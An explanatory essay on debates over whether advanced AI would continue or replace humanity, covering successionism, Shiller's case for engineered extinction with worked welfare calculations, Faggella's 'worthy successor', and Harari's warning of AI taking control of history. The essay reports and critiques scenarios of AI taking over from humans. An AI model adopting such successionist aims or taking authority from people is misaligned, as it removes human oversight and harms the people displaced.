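# Is advanced AI the next chapter of the human story? The arguments over human replacement and human augmentation

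## What does it mean to call AI the next chapter of the human story?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Some technologists and philosophers call this the next chapter of the human story because, in their view, machines would carry on what people began, and their success would count as humanity's own. Critics answer that such machines would end the story or take it out of human hands. Others hope to avoid the choice by raising human abilities or joining human minds to machines. The debate mixes predictions about what AI will do with opinions about what would be good, and people who share the predictions often hold different opinions.

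Its best-known quarrel took place at a party in Napa Valley, California, in July 2015. Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, and Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, argued into the small hours beside a swimming pool. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the scene in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome was almost certain to be good. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist", meaning that Musk thought less of some life forms merely because they were silicon and not carbon. (The usual spelling is "speciesist".)

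The insult is clearer than the view Page was endorsing. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report that drew on accounts from two of the guests, write that he predicted humans would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete until the best won. Musk gave a harsher version in court in April 2026, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this was fine as long as AI survived. The year is also in doubt, as Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, according to Fox Business's *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

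Musk's version deserves the most caution. He was suing OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, and he told the jury that the company existed because of Page's insult, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Tegmark wrote within about two years of the party and records no such remark about extinction. He does summarize Page as believing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, quotes those words in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) as an argument for replacing our species. But the words are Tegmark's paraphrase, and they concern the arrival of digital life, not the removal of people.

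In October 2026 Musk sounded much like Page when he posted on X that spreading "super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reproduced the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the operating system and then falls idle. Musk had used the metaphor before, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts. In 2014 he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it was unfortunately becoming more probable that they were. In 2025 he repeated the prediction without expressing regret.

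Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. He may be right, but the evidence is one line in an exchange about vocabulary. President Trump had just signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and Musk had adopted the term the day before, as Pearl reported in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still warned about AI's dangers. The bootloader metaphor doesn't require anyone to die, since a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader, but it does leave humans with nothing further to do.

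### A forecast, a description and a judgment

Musk makes the same prediction in all three posts but takes a different attitude to it in each. The phrase "next chapter" tends to obscure the difference between a prediction and an attitude. Someone who uses it may be predicting that AI will come to direct events, describing what AI will do as human history, or judging that all this is good.

None of these follows from the others. Suppose an AI ends up running settlements across the galaxy, but kills everyone on Earth, erases every record of them and turns the stars into paperclips, as in the pessimistic story in Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). The forecast has come true, but nothing human continues (unless having human makers is enough) and nothing good has taken its place. Now suppose people stay in command and use the AI as an instrument,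 like today's space probes, to run prison colonies. This would be a bad period of human history, but AI wouldn't be directing it. Or suppose nobody ever builds the AI. It might still be true that its civilisation would have been wise and happy, and its rule a good outcome, even if it had owed too little to human culture to count as part of human history.

Alexander also tells an optimistic story, in which AIs and part-machine humans settle the galaxy, make art, argue about philosophy and remember their human ancestors fondly. Biological humans stay on Earth or die out. Machines come to direct events in both stories, so even a strong argument that this will happen doesn't establish whether people should welcome it.

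Tegmark's history of life shows how easily a description can become a value judgement. He divides life into stages by how much of itself it can design. Bacteria are Life 1.0 because they evolve both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they evolve their bodies but learn, and so partly design, what they know and do. Life 3.0 would design its bodies as well. The classification is neutral, and a thoroughly re-engineered human would qualify as Life 3.0 just as a machine would. But Tegmark also praises Life 3.0 by calling it a "final upgrade" that would let the universe fulfil its potential. He doesn't infer that the change will go well for people, and he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute because he thought it might not.

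People can also use this description in place of an argument about value. In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Sigal Samuel describes meeting a researcher from a major AI company who said it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that because companies train AI on human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on. That may be true, but it concerns only where machine culture comes from. A culture can descend from ours and still be cruel, or have nobody in it who feels anything.

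### Five outcomes

"Replacement" here means that AI takes humanity's place, and humans die out or no longer affect what happens. "Augmentation" means using technology to expand what people can think and do while they remain the ones acting. A "merger" would join human minds to machines so closely that nobody could tell the two apart. Under "coexistence", humans and more capable minds both survive, and humans keep resources and some influence. In a "handover", humans survive but deliberately give AI the authority to direct society.

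| Outcome | Do biological humans survive? | Who decides? | Do the deciders descend from us? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | No, or only without influence | AI | No, though people built them |
| Augmentation | Yes | People with greater abilities | Yes |
| Merger | Those who don't merge might | Human-machine minds | In part; how far is disputed |
| Coexistence | Yes | Humans and more capable minds | Some of them |
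| Handover | Yes | AI, with human consent | No |

These are outcomes at a given time, and one could lead to another. A handover that people can't reverse might end in replacement, and a merger that everybody joined would leave no biological humans. Musk told the court in April 2026 that the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is "AI-human symbiosis". That could fit in either the augmentation row or the merger row, depending on whether the human is still doing the thinking.

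The last column is important. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres describes two camps, one that wants to build successors from scratch and one that wants to become the successors. AI successionism is the view that replacement by suitable AI would be good or at least acceptable. Many technologists reject it and hope instead for posthumans, beings that began as human or descend from humans and have capacities far beyond any present person's. One proposed route is uploading, which means running a copy of a particular human mind as software. Torres regards the two camps as rival branches of one movement, because the biological species would probably vanish if either succeeded.

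That last step depends on Torres's forecast that posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and expensive to keep, so coexistence would soon collapse into replacement. This may happen, but the argument assumes that powerful beings keep only what is useful to them, and people already spend money on wildlife and old buildings they could do without. Torres accepts that a person can consistently want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to survive. Coexistence therefore keeps its own row, even though it may prove hard to sustain.

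### When does extinction count as a loss?

The next-chapter framing leaves out a distinction Torres makes between terminal and final extinction. Extinction is terminal if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, and final if it also leaves no successor. If machines or posthumans outlived the last human, the extinction would be terminal but not final. A person who sees those successors as the next chapter can regard only final extinction as a loss, because otherwise the story continues.

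Torres points out that many futurists define "humanity" to include any successors our species might have, even non-biological ones. Some add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. On that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish within a few decades without "human extinction" occurring. Two people could therefore both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to save the species and the other wants to replace it.

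A well-known argument about why extinction is so bad also supports this view. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was far worse, because it alone removes the whole future. Torres, in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), calls this a further-loss view, meaning one that counts the missing future as well as the deaths. Torres cites an estimate that this future could contain at least 10^58 people across the universe, but they would be digital people living in computer simulations. Anyone moved by that number already places nearly all the future's value in minds without biological bodies, and would need a further reason to object to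 a future without *Homo sapiens*.

Having a successor would not help the people who died during the replacement. Torres observes that nearly everyone, including most of those who favour extinction, agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. Torres thinks nothing else makes it bad, a position they call an equivalence view. On this view, the end of the species would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose to have no children. It seems to follow that terminal and final extinction are equally bad whenever people die in the same way, and that a wholly voluntary, painless replacement would not be open to this objection. Someone with Torres's view can therefore object only to how replacement would come about, while a person who values the species, or its particular ways of living, for their own sake can object even to a voluntary, painless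 one.

### An old idea with a nearer date

The forecast that machines will succeed humans is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a newspaper letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" that people were creating their own successors, and he called for war to the death against the machines. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children*, presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and welcomed them as its heirs. Effective accelerationism, an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible, appeared in 2022. Its founder has written that the movement has "no particular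 allegiance to the biological substrate", Vox reports.

Butler and Moravec, writing more than a century apart, expected much the same thing but drew opposite conclusions. The timetable has changed most since then. When Tegmark surveyed opinion in 2017, most of the optimists expected human-level AI in twenty to a hundred years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure it would not come in his lifetime.

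As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that build them. They don't yet outperform people at everything, and the methods for making them do what their makers intend are still imperfect. But companies and governments must already decide how much authority to give them and how far to make them defer to people. In September 2025, staff from three of those companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, attended a symposium in New York on building a "worthy successor". This is the term of the symposium's organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, for an AI so valuable that humans should want it to determine the future.

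## Is advanced AI a continuation of human history or a break with it?

The kind of successor Faggella has in mind might continue human history or end it. The answer depends partly on how AI develops and partly on what "continue" means. Three arguments support continuity, but their premises differ so much that people who accept one often reject another.

### AI as one more technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most cautious of these arguments. It classes AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, while accepting that such technologies transform societies. Narayanan and Kapoor intend the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they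 object to treating it like a separate species, as both optimists and pessimists commonly do.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with how a technology comes to affect people. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, and other organisations adopt those products and slowly rearrange their work around them. Each stage can only go so fast, and the pace of the later ones depends more on people and institutions than on how capable the models are. Large effects should therefore take decades, which would give institutions time to shape them. In the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. This doesn't make the change small, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

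After another year of rapid progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that institutions need serious reform, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though when they tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

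People who expect superintelligence soon think AI will overcome those limits. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes their view that AI will take over most of the work of improving AI, soon far exceed people at nearly everything, and perhaps produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Some delays would remain, since patients in a drug trial take time to get better or worse. But much organisational delay comes from people learning, negotiating and deciding, and a sufficiently capable AI could do those things for them. Slow adoption would then no longer protect human control.

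Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they look. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers, and they decline to guess what follows the world they describe. So even if they're right, their argument supports continuity only for some decades. They regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent, but that is a separate claim that needs its own defence.

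### AI as an heir to human culture

AI might become much more than a tool and still belong to human history, because people made it out of their own words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues this in *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. He points out that any individual knows very little. In one classic study, most participants couldn't show where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they owned a bicycle and rode it often. Bicycles exist because the knowledge needed to make them is spread across many people and their records. AI companies train language models on those records, so the models are "compressed distillations" of a collective intelligence. He concludes that the models "are human intelligence", whether or not they are like individual people.

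The premises are plausible, but human origins alone don't settle how a machine will behave. Agüera y Arcas gives the example of "Sydney", the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that became jealous and possessive in conversation. He says a model needs to represent such behaviour to deal with people, even though nobody wants it to behave that way. A model therefore inherits a range of human behaviour, and its later training and instructions largely determine which parts it acts on. A scholar can similarly know a religion well without believing in it. Even if an AI did start with human values, they might not last.

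### AI as an evolutionary transition

Tegmark's Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 place machines in a sequence that began with bacteria. He defines life broadly, as a process that can maintain its complexity and replicate, and he thinks it replicates information, whatever material it is made of. If he is right, a machine that redesigns itself could be alive, and it would have developed from earlier life as people did. AI would then be a continuation of life, but it would continue human history only in the sense that human history continues the history of bacteria, and few people would count human cities as a success for bacteria.

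Agüera y Arcas connects AI to evolution more closely. He draws on the idea of a major evolutionary transition, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry developed in the 1990s. In such a transition, entities that used to reproduce separately join into a larger one that reproduces only as a whole. The parts specialise, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Single cells became animals and plants this way, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of eight transitions ends with language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and industry to the list. He argues that city dwellers have specialised so much that they could no more survive alone than a cell taken from a body. In his view, AI joins people and machines in another partnership, which makes it "neither alien to nor distinct from" the larger story of evolution.

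By a stricter standard, no such transition has happened yet. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, requires the combined human-AI unit to have offspring that inherit its traits, so that natural selection can favour some units over others. Today's language models influence people but don't reproduce along with them. Cities fail the same test. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* concludes from the criteria of the ecologist Yohay Carmel, who has looked for these transitions in human societies, that members of a society can become unable to live without one another even though the society has no such offspring. Agüera y Arcas's longer list of transitions depends on treating mutual dependence as sufficient.

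Rainey does think a human-AI individual could arise, and he describes two possible routes. AIs could begin to copy themselves and evolve, then enter a partnership with people, much as two ancient microbes combined to form the complex cell. Or each child could receive an AI derived from those its parents used. The second route needs no new biology. Rainey (2023) had already pointed out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that an AI device reproduces as soon as somebody copies its algorithms to a child's device. The AI must be handed down by a dependable rule, which a law or custom could supply. After many generations, selection might favour pairs in which neither partner could manage without the other.

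Few people would choose this kind of continuity. When Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg proposed the idea in 2025, they suggested that humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). They hoped that studying past transitions would help people keep their agency. Rainey's later paper explains the danger through the origin of the complex cell. One of the microbes behind it gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition ends up in charge, and the fact that humans made AI "would confer no protection".

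A human-AI unit could pass every evolutionary test without having a point of view, and without any human or machine experiencing its history as their own. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes whether such a unit evolves as one from what more it would need to be a single mind.

### The case for a break

The historian Yuval Noah Harari focuses on who is in charge. In September 2023 he warned an audience in London of the possible end of human history, by which he meant "the end of the period dominated by human beings" (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*). History would continue with something else in control.

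Harari gave two reasons for seeing AI as a break with human history. He said AI is the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself, whereas a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. He also thought it very likely that within a few years AI would consume everything people have created since the Stone Age and start producing a new culture from "an alien intelligence". In a later interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he stopped calling AI a tool. He was much less definite about when people would lose control, suggesting five, ten or thirty years.

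Harari's point about culture conflicts with Agüera y Arcas's, though both accept that AI learns from human culture. Agüera y Arcas focuses on the material used to train AI, while Harari focuses on what he expects AI to produce. Both could be right, because something that starts from human material can end up strange.

AI breaks with every earlier tool only if it chooses ends as well as means. A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, but a person chooses the temperature. Harari's argument therefore has three premises: earlier tools left the choice of ends to people, advanced AI won't, and history belongs to whoever makes that choice.

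People have never steered history as firmly as Harari's contrast implies, which is a problem for the first premise. Agüera y Arcas cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued that farming greatly harmed people's health and freedom, and he asks whether humans domesticated wheat or wheat domesticated humans. Once agriculture had taken hold, farmers had little choice about how to live. But dependence on wheat didn't put anyone else in command, and a world that nobody controls differs from one that an AI controls. Agüera y Arcas also treats AI as a special case, because unlike wheat it can model human behaviour, including the wish to dominate. However, he doesn't expect it to compete for human status, and he says AIs have no obligate drives of their own.

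The second premise is open to a philosophical objection. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only people set the standards by which a language model's output counts as correct or justified, and only people answer for the results. Greater capability doesn't change this, he says, because taking part in a practice of giving reasons requires a standing that skill alone cannot confer. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI that standing. Even without it, AI could acquire a great deal of power. A minister who signs whatever the software recommends is still answerable for the policy but has hardly chosen it. Harari's argument requires only that people lose the ability to choose, which could happen even if they kept all the responsibility.

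### Four things that could continue

The two sides often mean different things by history continuing. One meaning is causal descent, where the earlier beings produced the later ones. Another is resemblance in body, mind or way of life. A third is that the later beings remember the earlier ones and hold much the same values. The fourth is authorship, where the original group, including newcomers it has accepted as members, still decides what happens.

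| Who comes after | Causal descent | Resemblance | Shared memory and values | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One's children | Yes | Strong | Mostly, through upbringing | Yes, as they join the group that decides |
| A conquering people | No, though later generations may descend from both peoples | Strong | Little, unless the conquerors adopt them | No |
| Modern humans after Neanderthals | Slight, through interbreeding | Fairly strong | None known | No |
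| An AI civilisation | Yes, through manufacture and training | In language and reasoning, but not in body | Memory could be very full; values are uncertain | Only if people keep or share the power to decide |

Children meet all four criteria, so parents rarely have to ask which criterion matters. This helps explain the appeal of Moravec's phrase "mind children". There is a fair case that an AI descends from humans, and the word "children" suggests that it also meets the other three criteria, without any argument that it does.

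Whether an event breaks with history depends partly on whose history is meant. When the Aztec capital fell in 1521, its people lost control of their own history, even though their conquerors closely resembled them in body and mind. Human history as a whole continued without a break. Similarly, someone who says that AI would continue "our" history may mean the history of intelligent life, while a listener takes it to mean the history of people.

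People describe the Neanderthals as extinct, even though most people outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA and modern humans resembled Neanderthals far more than any computer resembles a person. A larger share of ancestry wouldn't necessarily mean that a species had survived either, as one of Rainey's biological examples shows. The facial tumours that spread among Tasmanian devils began as the cells of a devil and now pass from animal to animal as a separate lineage, evolving in ways that harm their hosts. The tumours descend from devils as directly as any young devil does, but if they killed the last devil, nobody would say that the species had continued in another form.

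An AI civilisation could do better than the tumours by a wide margin. It might remember the human past in more detail than any human generation has, and if it also cared about what people cared about, many would feel that something of theirs had survived. Memory alone wouldn't achieve that, since conquerors can keep excellent archives of the peoples they destroy. Even with memory and values intact, people might have no say in anything that happened. (If people became machines by degrees, there would also be the old puzzle of whether they were still the same people.)

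Harari and the normal-technology writers both care about authorship, but they disagree about whether people will keep it. Better evidence about how fast organisations adopt AI, and how much they let it decide, could narrow that disagreement. Harari and Agüera y Arcas both expect AI to become an agent. Their disagreement is over what makes a history one's own, which measuring AI's abilities would not settle.

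The dispute over whether AI continues human history involves facts and forecasts, but also definitions and values, which speakers often leave unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind 1,943 conclusions about AI reached by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The guests left about 42% of their value premises and 40% of their definitions unstated, but only 9% of their factual claims and 5% of their forecasts. On whether AI might cause a catastrophe, they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. Definitions and values played a larger part in disagreements about AI companions. One guest accepted that a chatbot had made people less lonely but doubted that this kind of relief was the good that mattered. Similarly, "AI is part of our story" sounds like a factual claim even when it depends mostly on a definition.

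Authorship is the criterion closest to what people fear when they say that AI would take history out of their hands. One difficulty with it is that most people who ever lived had almost no influence over great events, yet their lives were still part of human history. But they lived under the decisions of other people, whom they could sometimes persuade, resist or replace. It's reasonable to care about losing that, even if AI systems preserve and value the memory of humanity. Someone who cares mainly that knowledge and art endure can reasonably give authorship less weight.

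### What the story metaphor adds

Calling AI a "chapter" also implies a plot that leads somewhere, which none of these arguments establishes. Tegmark's version numbers suggest a series of upgrades, and so can a numbered list of evolutionary transitions. Yet Agüera y Arcas notes that for the last five transitions on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, the older forms are still around. Complex cells, for example, didn't replace bacteria. "Next" means only later, so what came before need not disappear. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, expects machines to surpass people at nearly everything that matters, but calls it a non sequitur that superior beings must therefore take over the cosmos. A sense of plot can also serve particular interests. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence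 as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

The phrase "the human story" also implies a single protagonist. In *Getting AI Right*, Manyika quotes the film *Ex Machina*, in which an inventor calls the creation of a machine that passes as human the greatest scientific event in "the history of man". His visitor replies that a conscious machine would belong to "the history of gods". Both assume that history has one hero and disagree only about who it is. Actual turning points had winners and losers. Agüera y Arcas recounts that the textile workers known as Luddites had helped to develop and test the new machinery before factory owners used it to get rid of them, and that for a century afterwards many industrial workers lived and died in terrible conditions. Their descendants became far richer. A story about "humanity" treats the workers and their descendants as one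 character who suffers for a while and is then rewarded.

Human history, unlike a story, has no reader who outlives the characters and can generally expect the next chapter to be worth reading. If AI takes over, the people alive at the time will live through it or die in it, and whether it counts as an advance will depend on who is judging and by what standard. Numbers and longevity are not adequate standards. Farming has made chickens extremely numerous, but as Agüera y Arcas remarks, nobody thinks battery hens are very successful because so many of them fit into a shed.

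## Why do some people think AI should replace humanity?

People who favour replacement usually think machines could produce more of something good than people can. For the philosopher Derek Shiller, that good is well-being. For Faggella, it is consciousness, along with kinds of value nobody has discovered yet. Effective accelerationists appeal to a direction they see in the universe. Moravec appealed to the hopes parents have for their children.

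### Machines as children

Moravec began *Mind Children* with the history of heredity, drawing on a theory that the first living things were clay crystals, which later gave way to organisms with DNA. He thought culture was now displacing DNA in the same way, because people pass on so much through speech, books and machines, and robots could carry that culture forward without human bodies. He expected people to benefit from the robots' work for a time. Then the robots would leave, like grown children, and humans, their elderly parents, would "silently fade away". He thought little would have to be lost, since the robots could remember almost everything about people, perhaps even how individual minds had worked.

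His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligent machines will be humanity's children, because people will build them and human culture will form their minds.
2. Good parents want their children to flourish and surpass them, and accept that the children will inherit the world.
3. So people should welcome intelligent machines as their heirs, even though humanity will fade away.

Moravec's comparison with parenthood may give people a reason to welcome machine children, but it gives them no reason to fade away. Children don't normally need their parents to die, and many would do a great deal to keep them alive. Parents die because their bodies wear out. The rest of humanity survives them, whereas the parents in Moravec's comparison are the whole species.

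*Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. It calls this a different kind of process from humans evolving from earlier apes. Moravec could answer that machines shaped by human culture would be much closer to us than llamas are to chimpanzees. That seems right, but even if some people valued such machines as their children, that wouldn't justify sterilising everyone else.

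The comparison is a better reason to create machine minds than to give way to them. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could give human lives more meaning. He starts from the "collective afterlife", the continuation of human-like lives after we die. Much of what people do now seems to depend on it. A scientist working on a cancer treatment that will take years to develop would probably see less point in the work if everyone were going to die next month. Artificial offspring could provide this afterlife, but they would do so just as well alongside biological humans, and having both would make it more likely that human-like lives continue.

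### Better lives from the same resources

Shiller's argument does require humans to make way. Writing in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, starts from the thought that fear of being superseded by cleverer creatures may be selfish. His case has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
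2. They will be able to leave out the ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires that spoil human lives, so artificial lives could be much better than ours.
3. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could get more well-being out of them than humans do.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who those future beings are.
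5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people who are alive at the time.

He concludes that people should engineer the extinction of the human race and leave its resources to the artificial creatures.

Shiller focuses mostly on the duty to future generations. Suppose a government must choose between burning cheap coal and conserving fuel. The choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so the two policies will have produced different people. People in the hotter world would owe their existence to the coal, so they couldn't complain that conservation would have made them better off. Yet most people still think burning the coal would be wrong. Shiller infers that the duty must be to avoid choosing the future with less well-being, rather than to avoid making particular future people worse off. He sees no good reason why such a duty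 would forbid making the future worse but not favour making it better. Also, nearly every big policy helps some future people and harms others, so a rule that counted only harms would forbid many worthwhile policies.

This is a strong argument for caring about the welfare of people whose identities aren't yet settled, but it less clearly applies to extinction. In the coal case, the people choosing have children and grandchildren under either policy, whereas extinction would leave people without descendants. Many people regard their children as the most important thing in their lives, so "comparatively low cost" may be badly wrong.

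Shiller tries to keep the cost down. He rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children. Humanity would end because each generation was smaller than the one before, or because one generation chose to have only artificial children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do. But if a large minority went on having babies, humanity wouldn't die out, so his plan works only if almost everyone comes to want it. (Whether the people who don't want it have a veto is a question about consent, which the welfare argument doesn't answer.)

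He also considers whether people could improve themselves instead, but argues that human bodies didn't evolve to be easy to repair, so it would probably be easier to start from scratch. Even perfected humans would need food and a lot of space, and the same resources would go further with beings that didn't eat. If the diversity humans add makes the world better, he says, a token number in small communities would be enough, and everything else could go to the artificial population.

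Shiller extends this reasoning to animals in a footnote, saying it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, since the lives of wild animals are desperate and uncertain. Yet he tells people who value natural diversity that an artificial population could occupy part of the Earth and return the rest to nature. He could support keeping wild animals for the sake of diversity, as he would keep a few humans, but the welfare argument alone would favor eradicating them.

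Shiller recognises that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that anyone could know whether artificial minds existed. He adds, fairly, that this doesn't settle the moral question, since better science might one day remove the doubt. But anyone who had to decide before then and chose to replace humanity would be giving up lives that certainly contain some happiness for lives that might contain none.

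### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that doubt. Let one unit be the well-being in an average human life. Suppose that over the next thousand years the Earth could support either 100 billion human lives, worth one unit each, or 200 billion artificial lives, worth three units each. The human future is then worth 100 billion units and the artificial one 600 billion. Suppose also that the transition causes the last 10 billion humans to lose half a unit each through loneliness or grief, a total loss of 5 billion units.

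Let *p* be the probability that the artificial beings have any welfare at all. If they have none, their civilisation adds nothing to the total. In billions of units, the expected value of replacement is 600*p* − 5, and the value of keeping humans is 100. Replacement therefore has the higher expected value only if *p* is above 105/600, or 17.5%.

The 17.5% threshold is based on the assumption that artificial beings would be twice as numerous as humans and three times as well off. If they were only as numerous as humans and 20% better off, the threshold would rise to 87.5%. If there were a trillion of them with ten units of welfare each, it would fall to about 1%. A supporter of replacement can therefore outweigh almost any doubt about machine welfare by assuming a large enough population. The energy efficiency such a population would require is also a guess. A human body runs on about 100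 watts and one leading AI chip can draw ten times as much, although people also use a lot of energy on farming, heating and travel. Nobody knows how many chips a mind with welfare would need, or whether chips can produce one at all.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the successors suffer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their lives are as bad as Shiller hopes they will be good. The chance of good lives would then have to exceed 27.5%, because ten percentage points of that chance would only offset the risk of bad lives.

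So far the calculation has treated humans and machines as alternatives, but both populations might exist together. The table compares four policies, in billions of units, on the assumption that only full replacement involves the loss from the transition.

| Policy | Successors certainly have welfare | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full replacement | 595 | 295 | 55 |
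| Humans keep a tenth of the shared resources | 550 | 280 | 64 |
| Both populations at full size, with no competition for resources | 700 | 400 | 160 |

If humans and their successors don't compete for resources, replacing humanity is worse than keeping both, however likely the successors are to have welfare. Even if the successors are certain to flourish, removing humanity loses 100 billion units of human well-being and adds 5 billion units of misery. Shiller's conclusion therefore depends on scarcity as much as on machine welfare. If the two populations do compete, keeping a tenth of the resources for humans reduces total well-being by about 8% if the successors are certain to have welfare, and preserves something of value if they have no welfare.

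If humans and machines compete only partially, replacement comes out ahead only when *p* multiplied by *d* is more than 17.5%, where *p* is the probability that machines have welfare and *d* is the share of the artificial lives that a full-sized human population would prevent. If *p* is 50%, humans would have to prevent more than 35% of the artificial lives. The real share could be tiny, because machines don't need air or farmland and might do well in space. But someone who wanted the largest possible total welfare would still want machines to have the Earth too, if machines could use it better than people do.

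All this assumes that we should care about total well-being. A person who cares about the average could favour replacement even without scarcity. If the successors certainly have welfare, a world of machines averages three units per life (leaving aside the transition), while a world with both populations averages about 2.3. Shiller hints at something similar when he says it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of diversity. But caring only about the average has an unpleasant result, since it implies that a child with a happy life makes the world worse whenever everyone else is happier. This holds even for a human child born into a world with room for everybody, who hasn't taken a better life away from anyone.

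If humanity were about to die out anyway, the alternative to artificial successors would be worth nothing. At the same cost of 5 billion units, creating them would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.8%. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, they think it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve and hand down humanity's value. *Why I am not a successionist* also says that a worthy successor would be worth trying to build if extinction were nearly inevitable. People can support a successor as a safeguard without wanting humanity to die out.

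### Faggella's worthy successor

Shiller compares lives by how well they go for those who live them. Faggella is more interested in what a mind could discover or become. In Wired's account, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself."

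He argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and he compares it to a flame, with humanity as the torch that currently carries it. He sees no reason to think that humans are the best possible torch. An AI might carry the flame much further and have experiences, and forms of moral value, that people can't imagine. He concludes that if the flame is what matters, people should build the better torch and let it carry the flame onward.

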